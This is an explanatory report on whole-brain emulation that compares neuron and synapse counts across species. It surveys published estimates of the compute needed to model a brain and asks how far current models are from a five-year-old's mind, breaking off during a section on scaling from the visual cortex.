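# Whole-brain emulation: the compute it needs, the models that exist, and their distance from a five-year-old's mind

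## What emulating a brain means and how large the task is

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is the attempt to reproduce a brain's workings on a computer, neuron by neuron, so that the model behaves as the brain does and for the same reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford, describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware.

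Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what had become of that plan. It divides the work into recording the activity of living brains, mapping the wiring of dead ones, and building computer models from both kinds of data. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Many of those scientists want an emulated brain on which they can run any experiment. Clinicians see a way to try out treatments, and some people hope that AI systems with an architecture like the human brain's would share human values more readily.

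### Neurons and the models that stand for them

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Branches called dendrites collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries the cell's signal onward. The cell keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, ion channels (protein pores in the membrane) open, charged atoms rush through, and the voltage jumps and falls back within a few milliseconds. This pulse is called a spike. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in human recordings often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline and can reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. In the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, most neurons pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

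A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. In the most common kind, a spike at the end of the axon releases a chemical that slightly raises (excitation) or lowers (inhibition) the receiving cell's voltage. Some neurons also share gap junctions, which are direct electrical links. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

Synapses change with use. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for years. Neurons also grow new connections and prune old ones. Neuroscientists call all of these changes plasticity, and the brief ones short-term plasticity. Below, "plasticity" alone means the lasting changes, which are the basis of learning and memory. A model whose connections never change can react to the world but cannot learn from it as a brain does.

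Neuromodulation is slower chemical signalling, by substances such as dopamine and serotonin, that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules whose effects last from seconds to hours. Electron microscopy, the source of nearly all connectomes, captures very little of this chemistry.

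A computer model of a neuron can leave out most of that biology or keep a good deal of it. The point neuron leaves out the cell's shape. Its usual version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, follows a single equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the voltage, I is the total current from the synapses, and R is the resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. Whenever V reaches the threshold, the program registers a spike, passes it to the neurons downstream and resets V. Under a steady input the voltage moves towards V_rest + R·I, so the neuron fires repeatedly only if that value is above the threshold.

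A multi-compartment model keeps the neuron's shape. The modeller divides the branches into connected pieces, gives each piece its own voltage and ion channels, and lets current flow between neighbours. Two signals that arrive on the same branch can then combine differently from two that arrive on separate branches, whereas a point neuron simply adds them. This detail requires more parameters, the adjustable numbers in the equations, and modellers have to measure or guess each one. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the physician who led the 2025 review, says that even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters and that detailed ones often have millions.

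### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one computer run another's programs by reproducing the original machine's low-level operations. In their usage, an emulation mimics a system's internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description", while a simulation mimics only its outward results.

They also put the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes by a rule f, and produces its output O by a rule g:

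x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where I is now the input from outside. A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the system if, with the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system only if F also matches f, once each state of the model has its partner in the original. Taken strictly, this would rule out brains. Chaotic systems drift apart from the smallest difference at the start, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something that the original might equally well have done.

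Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word, trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably generate a plausible but invented answer, whereas a true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. This is because a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain.

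The argument is strong when applied to the private contents of one mind, but much weaker against the idea of a machine with general abilities. It does not rule out a program that talks, counts and plans as well as a five-year-old without containing anything from a particular child's mind.

Other writers use "emulation" and "simulation" more loosely. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes an emulation as a "mechanistic" simulation at the scale of the whole brain. Schons is inconsistent, denying in his essay that language models are brain simulators but calling them widely successful brain simulation models in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Below, "simulation" keeps its strict sense, and a "simulation run" is any execution of a brain model, faithful or not.

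The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to build a predictive model of the human brain. In its first campaign, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, while researchers record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner and, in separate sessions, a magnetic recording technique. Such non-invasive methods do not resolve single neurons or single spikes. A model of these data might predict activity across the brain very well and still contain no neurons. Whether it could count as an emulation depends on the chosen level of description, which could in principle be whole brain regions.

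### How much detail an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation. The highest level represents the brain as abstract modules that process information, and the lowest includes quantum interactions within molecules. Point neurons belong to the spiking-network level. Multi-compartment neurons belong to the next level down, which adds ion channels and voltages, and the level below that adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals.

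Emulation is practical only if the modeller can ignore detail below some level. Physicists call this scale separation. For example, one can predict the large-scale behaviour of a laser without following each atom, because small-scale events affect it only in aggregate. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so small events can keep altering the whole flow. If tiny molecular events likewise keep altering what the whole brain does, then by Sandberg and Bostrom's own account whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

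In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole-brain emulation, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks and chemical concentrations. Two thought coarser models might do, and two thought a first emulation might need to track the states and positions of protein complexes. These were guesses by a small group of enthusiasts, but nobody has since measured how much detail is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat this as an open empirical question, and list hormones, gap junctions and non-neuronal cells among the things an emulation might have to include.

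They do set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of the same review, give the criteria in one sentence. The model must

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use point neurons or something more detailed;
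- run at the timescale of spikes.

The list includes neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, so a model could qualify as a minimal brain emulation without being able to learn anything. This matters a great deal when the comparison is with a child. Schons's guide sets a higher standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which must have multi-compartment neurons, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body.

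Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can meet the minimum criteria without being accurate. Researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the model's predictions with a real brain. Wiring alone does not reveal how strongly one cell drives another, so a model might have every synapse in the right place but the wrong strength on most of them. Such a model would satisfy all five criteria but behave nothing like the animal.

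The phrase "whole brain" also needs a threshold, and the review gives two. Its full text sets the minimum for a whole-brain model at 90% of the neurons, while its website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The choice affects whether the best-known fruit fly model qualifies. That model has about 127,400 neurons, and estimates for the adult fly brain run from 130,000 to 140,000, so it covers between 91% and 98%. It meets the 90% threshold on every estimate but reaches 95% only on the lower ones. In this report, "whole brain" means at least 90% of neurons, which is the full text's threshold for both models and recordings.

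### Five nervous systems

The neuron counts, volumes and most of the synapse counts below come from the two versions of the review. The ratios follow by division.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 5,000 to 6,200 | about 20 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | no full count yet | unknown | 0.08 mm³ |
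| Fruit fly | 130,000 to 140,000 | over 50 million | about 400 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | 63 to 70 million | about 200 billion (extrapolated) | about 3,000 | 420 to 460 mm³ |
| Human (adult) | about 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1,000 to 12,000 | 1.0 to 1.4 million mm³ |

The figures for the worm and the fly come from maps. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, gives the same 50 million synapses for the fly. The mouse figure is much less certain. It is the density in one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, around 500 million synapses, multiplied by the volume of the whole brain. Most of a mouse's neurons, about 52 million, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain where the synapse density may be quite different.

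Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain span a factor of ten. The best one covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and comes to 164 trillion, give or take 17%. Even its low end, 136 trillion, exceeds the "some 100 trillion" that Gawrylewski's 2026 *Scientific American* article, *The brain, solved*, gives for the entire brain. So the true total is probably above the bottom of the tenfold range, but how far above is unclear.

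Neuron counts also understate how much larger a human brain is than a fly's. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but 2 million to 20 million times as many synapses. About 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex.

### Three targets and three questions

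"Simulating a five-year-old" can mean several things, which differ enormously in difficulty.

One target is a faithful copy of one child's brain, with that child's memories and habits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this an individual brain emulation, whose activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other's. It requires data from that child's brain, because brains of the same species differ in detail. Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and that genetically identical flies each keep their own bias toward turning left or right for days. Current mapping methods preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices, so they can't be used on a living child.

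A brain-like model with a five-year-old's abilities is a looser target, because it would work as a child's brain does without copying any particular child's. The closest category in Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme is the "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Its builders could combine data from many brains and fill gaps with statistical rules, but they would still have to model plasticity accurately because the model must be able to learn.

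The remaining target is a five-year-old-level mind that does not copy a brain. It would be an AI system with the range of abilities of a typical five-year-old, including the ability to learn. Its builders could use any architecture that works and would not need a connectome or brain recordings. Building such a system would be little evidence of how close anyone is to emulating a brain.

Each target requires evidence on up to three questions, and people often mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

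Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) that a computer performs each second. FLOP alone means a total number of operations. The speed of a model that already runs can be measured directly as its slowdown, the number of seconds of computer time needed for one second of brain time. A 2024 run at Fudan University, which Schons calls the closest thing so far to a true human brain model, had 86 billion neurons and a slowdown of 120. But the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan that was a million times too coarse to show single cells.

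Fidelity is how accurately a model represents the brain. No model reproduces everything the worm C. elegans does, even though an ordinary computer has more than enough power for its 300 neurons and biologists have had a wiring diagram since 1986. Researchers still lack data on how those neurons behave. They test fidelity by comparing a model with recordings it has not seen, or by silencing the same neuron in the model and the animal and comparing the effects.

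Ability means what the system can do, regardless of how it works inside. Language models have many abilities without being faithful to any brain. Even a brain model that is faithful in many respects might do very little. Testing a brain model's abilities fully requires embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body through which it senses and acts. A child's mind also has to keep learning while it acts, over days and years, and a few minutes of recorded brain activity cannot show whether a model would do the same.

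## Compute estimates from counting neurons and synapses

Most estimates of the computing power a brain model needs begin with a count. The estimator counts the parts of the brain that handle signals, multiplies by the number of times a second a program must update each part, and multiplies again by the arithmetic in one update:

FLOP/s = number of parts × updates per second × FLOP per update

The parts are usually synapses, which far outnumber neurons.

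People who use this formula disagree mainly about its inputs. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at every synapse and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark assumed twice as many connections per neuron but only one firing a second, which gives 10¹⁵. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists nine such estimates, from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ in various units. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because they all rely on the same method, and a flaw in it would make them all wrong.

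### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when AI systems might match human abilities. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, giving the most weight to counting. His basic calculation covers what happens when a spike reaches a synapse.

| | Low | High |
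|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at each synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith differs most from earlier writers on the firing rate, which several of them assumed was around 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast in bursts, but each spike uses energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the brain's energy supply to calculate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex. He also found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings tend to show higher rates, like the 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in the human data described earlier, but recording methods detect active cells more easily and may miss many neurons that rarely fire. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

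His low figure for the work per spike covers a single addition, of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure also covers details that this addition leaves out. A real synapse's effect rises and fades over many milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP for this in 2010. Neurotransmitter release is also random, and the probability that a spike releases any may be less than 10% at one site and more than 90% at another. Carlsmith expects that a program could imitate this with random numbers and little compute. One of his experts, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter, thought it was an open question whether the brain uses this randomness in more complicated ways.

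The high end of the range is 10,000 times the low end. The FLOP per spike accounts for a factor of 100, and the synapse count and the firing rate account for a factor of 10 each. Learning what a synapse has to compute would therefore narrow the range more than a perfect count of the brain's synapses would.

A program must also work out when each neuron fires. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for this. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, but calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

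Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are subjective probabilities, and he warns that his choice of experts may have favoured those sympathetic to low estimates.

Carlsmith's conclusions concern matching the brain's abilities and are of little use for estimating what it takes to copy a brain. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge to learn how many are enough to build another. The count does not reveal the minimum needed, and the new bridge need not resemble the old one. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, so he leaves consciousness and personal identity aside. His figure therefore applies most directly to a system that matches a five-year-old's abilities without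 necessarily copying a brain. An emulation might need far more computing power to do the same things.

The figure also covers only running the finished software. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites, used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Brain models similarly need extra compute, because modellers must fit the parameters to data before the model is useful. Zanichelli and colleagues judged the compute for this fitting too variable to estimate and left it out of their figures.

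### Updating by the clock or by the spike

Carlsmith's calculation assumes that a synapse costs nothing until a spike reaches it. Many brain simulators work differently. They advance time in fixed steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and update every neuron and every synapse at each step whether or not anything has happened there. Even at one operation per update, and with the lowest synapse count, this requires

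10¹⁴ synapses × 10⁴ steps per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, the same brain requires

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, although the biology is the same in both. Longer time steps narrow the gap, and at one step per millisecond the first estimate falls to 10¹⁷.

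An event-driven program can skip the quiet periods if it can calculate what would have happened in them. Suppose the effect of a spike fades exponentially with a time constant τ. The program stores the time of the last spike. When the next one arrives after a gap Δt, the program multiplies the old value by e^(−Δt/τ), which replaces thousands of small steps with one calculation.

Event-driven simulation does not work for every model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for a neuron's ion channels, has channels that respond continuously to changing voltage, so simulators usually have to update it at every time step. A common compromise is to update neurons at every time step and synapses only when a spike arrives. Keeping track of events also takes computation, which can use up much of the saving in a densely connected, active network. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven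 methods in practice reduce the total compute by a few orders of magnitude, which is still a larger difference than most disagreements about synapse counts make.

### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap takes the level of detail as the main unknown and estimates the cost at each level. These are the figures for five of its eleven levels, as Carlsmith reports them:

| Level | What the program represents | FLOP/s |
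|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | single neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Metabolome | concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | the condition of the cell's molecular machinery | 10²⁷ |
| Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | random events, molecule by molecule | 10⁴³ |

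The roadmap mostly assumes updates at fixed time steps, which is one reason its figure for spiking networks is higher than anything in Carlsmith's range. The numbers are rough, and Carlsmith notes that the spiking figure doesn't follow from the method behind the rest of the chart. With 10¹⁵ parts, 10 FLOP per part and 1,000 steps a second, that method would give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the roadmap's compute estimates as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which leaves out the single-molecule figure. They give its storage estimates as 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits (about 600 terabytes to more than 10²⁷ bytes).

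Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured a level of detail somewhere from spiking networks to chemical concentrations, and the compute estimates within that range alone differ by a factor of ten million. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. On these figures, one El Capitan has enough raw speed for the spiking level, while the chemical level would take about six million of them. Whether today's computers are fast enough therefore depends almost entirely on how much detail an emulation needs.

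### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues avoid guessing the right level. Instead they work out two reference cases by counting the operations in specific equations:

- The simplified lower bound uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each spike produces a current at the synapse that rises and then decays.
- The "moderately complex" case divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels. Its synapses also have short-term plasticity, which the model represents as a pool of resources that spikes deplete and that then recovers.

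On these assumptions, a single modern GPU (a chip that does many calculations in parallel) could emulate a worm or fly brain. A mouse brain would need a small cluster of GPUs and a human brain a very large one.

One estimate for the mouse is 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. For 70 million neurons, that comes to between 2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. These figures are too low for a program that updates every synapse at every time step. A mouse neuron has about 3,000 synapses, so at 10,000 steps a second, even one operation per update would take 30 million operations a second per neuron. The estimate therefore seems to assume that synapses update only when a spike arrives, or that the time steps are much longer.

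If a human neuron needed as much compute and memory as a mouse neuron, 86 billion of them would need 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. In his essay, Schons gives similar figures for a simple neuron, 1 to 10 million operations a second and 1 to 100 kilobytes. At that rate, a human brain would need between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Schons also led the 2025 review, so his figures are not independent confirmation. He expects a human model to need about 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating.

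Neither scenario is an upper bound. Both leave out neuromodulation and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and some researchers think a realistic neuron needs hundreds of compartments. Both also omit long-term plasticity, and so the compute needed for learning, which is the most serious omission for a child's mind.

The compute that learning would add depends on the learning rule. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a widely used rule, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. A program can apply this rule whenever a spike occurs, using perhaps a few times as much compute as the spike itself. But if learning also depends on chemical changes inside each synapse between spikes, the program has to keep updating quiet synapses too. Updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses once a second, at 100 FLOP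 per update, would add 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This total stays manageable because learning is slow enough to allow infrequent updates. Updating every 0.1 milliseconds would make it 10,000 times larger.

### How much detail the brain's signals require

Carlsmith noticed that some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs to include more, while others start with the brain's full biological complexity and ask for evidence that a modeller can safely leave anything out. There isn't enough evidence to satisfy either group, so experts' conclusions often depend on where they started.

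Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect what a brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives and sends the right signals can therefore replace the cell, however much of its chemistry the model omits. The argument is sound, but the right signals include those the cell will send after experience has changed it, so the model must include, in some form, any internal state that carries this change.

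#### Dendrites

Much of the technical dispute is about what point-neuron models leave out in the dendrites. Signals that reach the same stretch of dendrite at about the same time can have a stronger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Beniaguev and colleagues measured this complexity indirectly in a 2020 preprint, published in a journal in 2021. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They then trained a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units, to predict the model's output millisecond by millisecond. The preprint's network had seven layers of 128 channels each. It predicted the timing of spikes very accurately and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage of the cell body. Carlsmith takes this to suggest that if every neuron needed such a network, a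 brain might take around 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.

The experiment shows that a network of this size is enough to imitate the cell, but it does not show that the cell's contribution to the brain requires one so large. Carlsmith's full report cites Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018), who modelled a different kind of pyramidal cell with inputs like those in a living brain. A much simpler formula, which added up all the inputs and then applied a single nonlinear step, predicted that cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy. The two studies used different cells and inputs, so both results may be correct.

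Both teams also tested their approximations against another computer model. Simple models do moderately well when tested against living cells. An integrate-and-fire neuron with a moving threshold predicted about 60% of one pyramidal cell's spikes and 82% of the spikes of an interneuron, a cell that usually acts on its neighbours. But the researchers injected the current artificially in that test, and injecting current straight into the cell body bypasses the dendrites. Nobody can yet record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so nobody knows which input patterns a model must handle.

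The total depends heavily on the choice of neuron model. The first two rows of this table use per-neuron compute figures that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published in 2004, and the third multiplies his Hodgkin–Huxley figure by five. No row includes the compute for synapses, although the deep network takes synaptic inputs directly.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
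|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 5,000 to 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 6 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network of the Beniaguev type | about 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |

Modellers can also choose a level of detail between these rows. Linssen and Koene describe methods that start from a neuron with thousands of compartments and merge them step by step. The errors grow gradually as compartments are merged, and there is no obvious point to stop. Zanichelli and colleagues say two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, but their judgment concerns particular neuron behaviours, and nobody has tested it on a whole brain.

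#### Neuromodulators, hormones and glia

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that neurons and their connections are the right level to emulate. In *Everything and More* (2022), he writes that emulation is attractive because its builders could copy a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. That is plausible only if they know which parts to copy, and most theorists have assumed that the wiring diagram is enough.

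Mandelbaum's main evidence against this assumption is neuromodulation. A neuromodulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, and can turn a whole circuit on or off. In *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing any of the brain's wiring. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol influence aggression, and they don't appear in a wiring diagram either. Mandelbaum thinks it implausible that chemistry can change the basic function of every neuron yet make no difference to the mind.

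Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. One is to say that the mind's working parts lie below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. Emulation would still be possible in principle but would need much more data, and if it had to copy every molecule, it would be unfeasible even in the medium to far term. The other is to accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences. He doesn't claim that this theory is true, only that it hasn't been ruled out. If it is true, he suspects that an upload would lack more than experience. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and therefore no reason to do anything.

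The evidence about neuromodulators is strong, but it is mainly evidence against copying only the wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme already includes levels with chemical concentrations, and a modeller could add dopamine or cortisol to a spiking network. The argument about desire rests on a more contested premise. A program can pursue goals even if no one has shown that it feels anything, though Mandelbaum would reply that its designers or users supply those goals.

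Carlsmith had earlier given a reason to think that such additions would need little extra compute, even though they can matter a great deal to the brain's performance. Neuromodulators act more slowly than spikes and less precisely in space, so a program can update them less often and in fewer places. If a model tracked 100 of them separately at each of 10¹¹ neurons, ten times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, it would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well within his range. The brain also has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, so even if each one needed as much compute as a neuron, including them would only double the neurons' share of the total.

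This resolves the worry about computing power but not the one about data. To include 100 neuromodulators, a modeller has to know where each is released, which cells have receptors for it and what those receptors do. Electron microscopy provides very little of this information, so Mandelbaum's objection is much more serious for a brain model's fidelity than for its speed.

#### Molecular state

Changes inside cells raise the same problem at a finer scale. Linssen and Koene point out that brain activity switches genes on and off, and that lasting memories depend on the production of new proteins. Small molecular differences can also influence how well a person thinks. Genetic studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. One well-studied gene affects working memory through an enzyme that breaks down dopamine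 in the front of the brain.

An emulation may not need to track molecules one by one. A model might represent the gene for the dopamine enzyme as a single number that sets how fast dopamine disappears. Simulating molecules directly is also far from feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at most a few microseconds, whereas an ion channel may take milliseconds or longer to open. They expect such simulations to help indirectly, by supplying parameters for simpler models. This would work for any molecular process whose effects can be summarised in a few numbers, but nobody has shown that all the processes behind learning can be summarised this way.

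### Settling the question by functional tests

Linssen and Koene propose measuring what is lost with each simplification instead of arguing in advance about the right level of detail. In their procedure, builders first decide what the model should reproduce and turn those targets into tests. They then vary the design and look for the version that scores best within a given budget. The paper assumes that emulation is feasible, so it does not answer Mandelbaum's doubts.

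The proposed tests cover two levels, network activity and behaviour. Tests of network activity would compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons and responses to stimulation. Behavioural tests would cover memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding, using standard tasks such as finding a way through a maze or recalling an item from several steps back in a sequence. The aim is to match the original rather than to score highly, so an emulation of a person with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

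Some choices are easy to study this way because builders can run the same model twice with different settings. Halving the time step usually makes the simulation more accurate but doubles the computation. Steps that are too long can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony, an error that fades as the steps get shorter. Numerical precision is another such setting. Computers often store a number in 64 bits, but some neural models work with 8 or fewer, and saving even a few bits per synapse adds up over 10¹⁴ synapses. Researchers have compared a detailed and a simplified model of the mouse's primary visual cortex by testing how well each performed visual tasks.

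The proposal has limits, several of which Linssen and Koene acknowledge. Researchers have not agreed on a set of tests or a passing score. They generally cannot read the meaning of a pattern of spikes, so they may not know which mismatches matter. Even a model that passed every test might differ from the original in ways nobody had thought to check. Tests given on one day would also miss slow failures of learning, so a model meant to develop as a child does would need testing over months.

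The method also needs a good model to start from. Researchers can find out whether gap junctions or a particular neuromodulator are dispensable by removing them from a working model and seeing what goes wrong. If the full model already behaves wrongly, they learn much less from its failure after a change. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that a successful model of a simple nervous system would put an upper limit on the complexity required, and that researchers could then simplify it in a principled way. In 2020 Larson said that no model yet captured even half of the worm's biological behaviour.

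## Compute estimates from function, energy and communication

Counting synaptic operations gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which assumes that those operations are the right things to count. Other estimates start from a machine that can already do what one part of the brain does, from the energy the brain uses, or from the number of messages its neurons exchange.

### Scaling up from the retina

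If a program can do what some piece of the brain does, one can measure the computing power the program uses and multiply by the size of the rest of the brain. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, applied this functional method to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its output to the brain along a million nerve fibres, the axons of its ganglion cells. Each fibre signals differences in light, across space or over time, in one patch of the image, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. Robot-vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

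10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His figure is therefore an estimate of the compute needed to match the brain's abilities, and a model that includes every neuron would need more.

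The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith notes that it can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and adapt to changes in brightness. More recent models are meant to capture all of this by predicting the ganglion cells' spikes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a neural network on salamander cells in 2019. If one copy could model 2,500 cells, it would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, would need about 10⁸ if every cell required its own copy. Modeling a million ganglion cells would therefore take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue.

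Part of the gap may reflect the difference between doing the retina's job and reproducing its signals. The networks may also be much larger than necessary, since researchers have done little to find the smallest one that works. The salamander network processes images of only 50 by 50 pixels, yet uses about as much computing power as programs that recognise objects in far larger colour pictures.

The multiplier for scaling from retina to brain is also uncertain. A brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as a retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg replied that the two tissues differ too much in structure to scale that way and preferred to compare neuron counts. Across these choices, Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second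 for the brain, while the networks that predict spikes give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Scaling up a compute estimate for the retina cannot correct for differences in kind between the retina and the rest of the brain. Signals pass through the retina mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. Retinal neurons also have fewer connections, and the retina performs one specialised set of tasks. It is probably less plastic too, which is a serious drawback when the estimate is meant for a child's brain. Still, several retina researchers told Carlsmith that scaling up was reasonable. One of them, Markus Meister, saw nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell. Moravec argued that the retina may have evolved to do more computation for its size than average brain tissue, because sight is so important.

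### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith applied the same method to the visual cortex, using programs that sort images into 1,000 categories. One, EfficientNet-B2, includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person does. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the program would use about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

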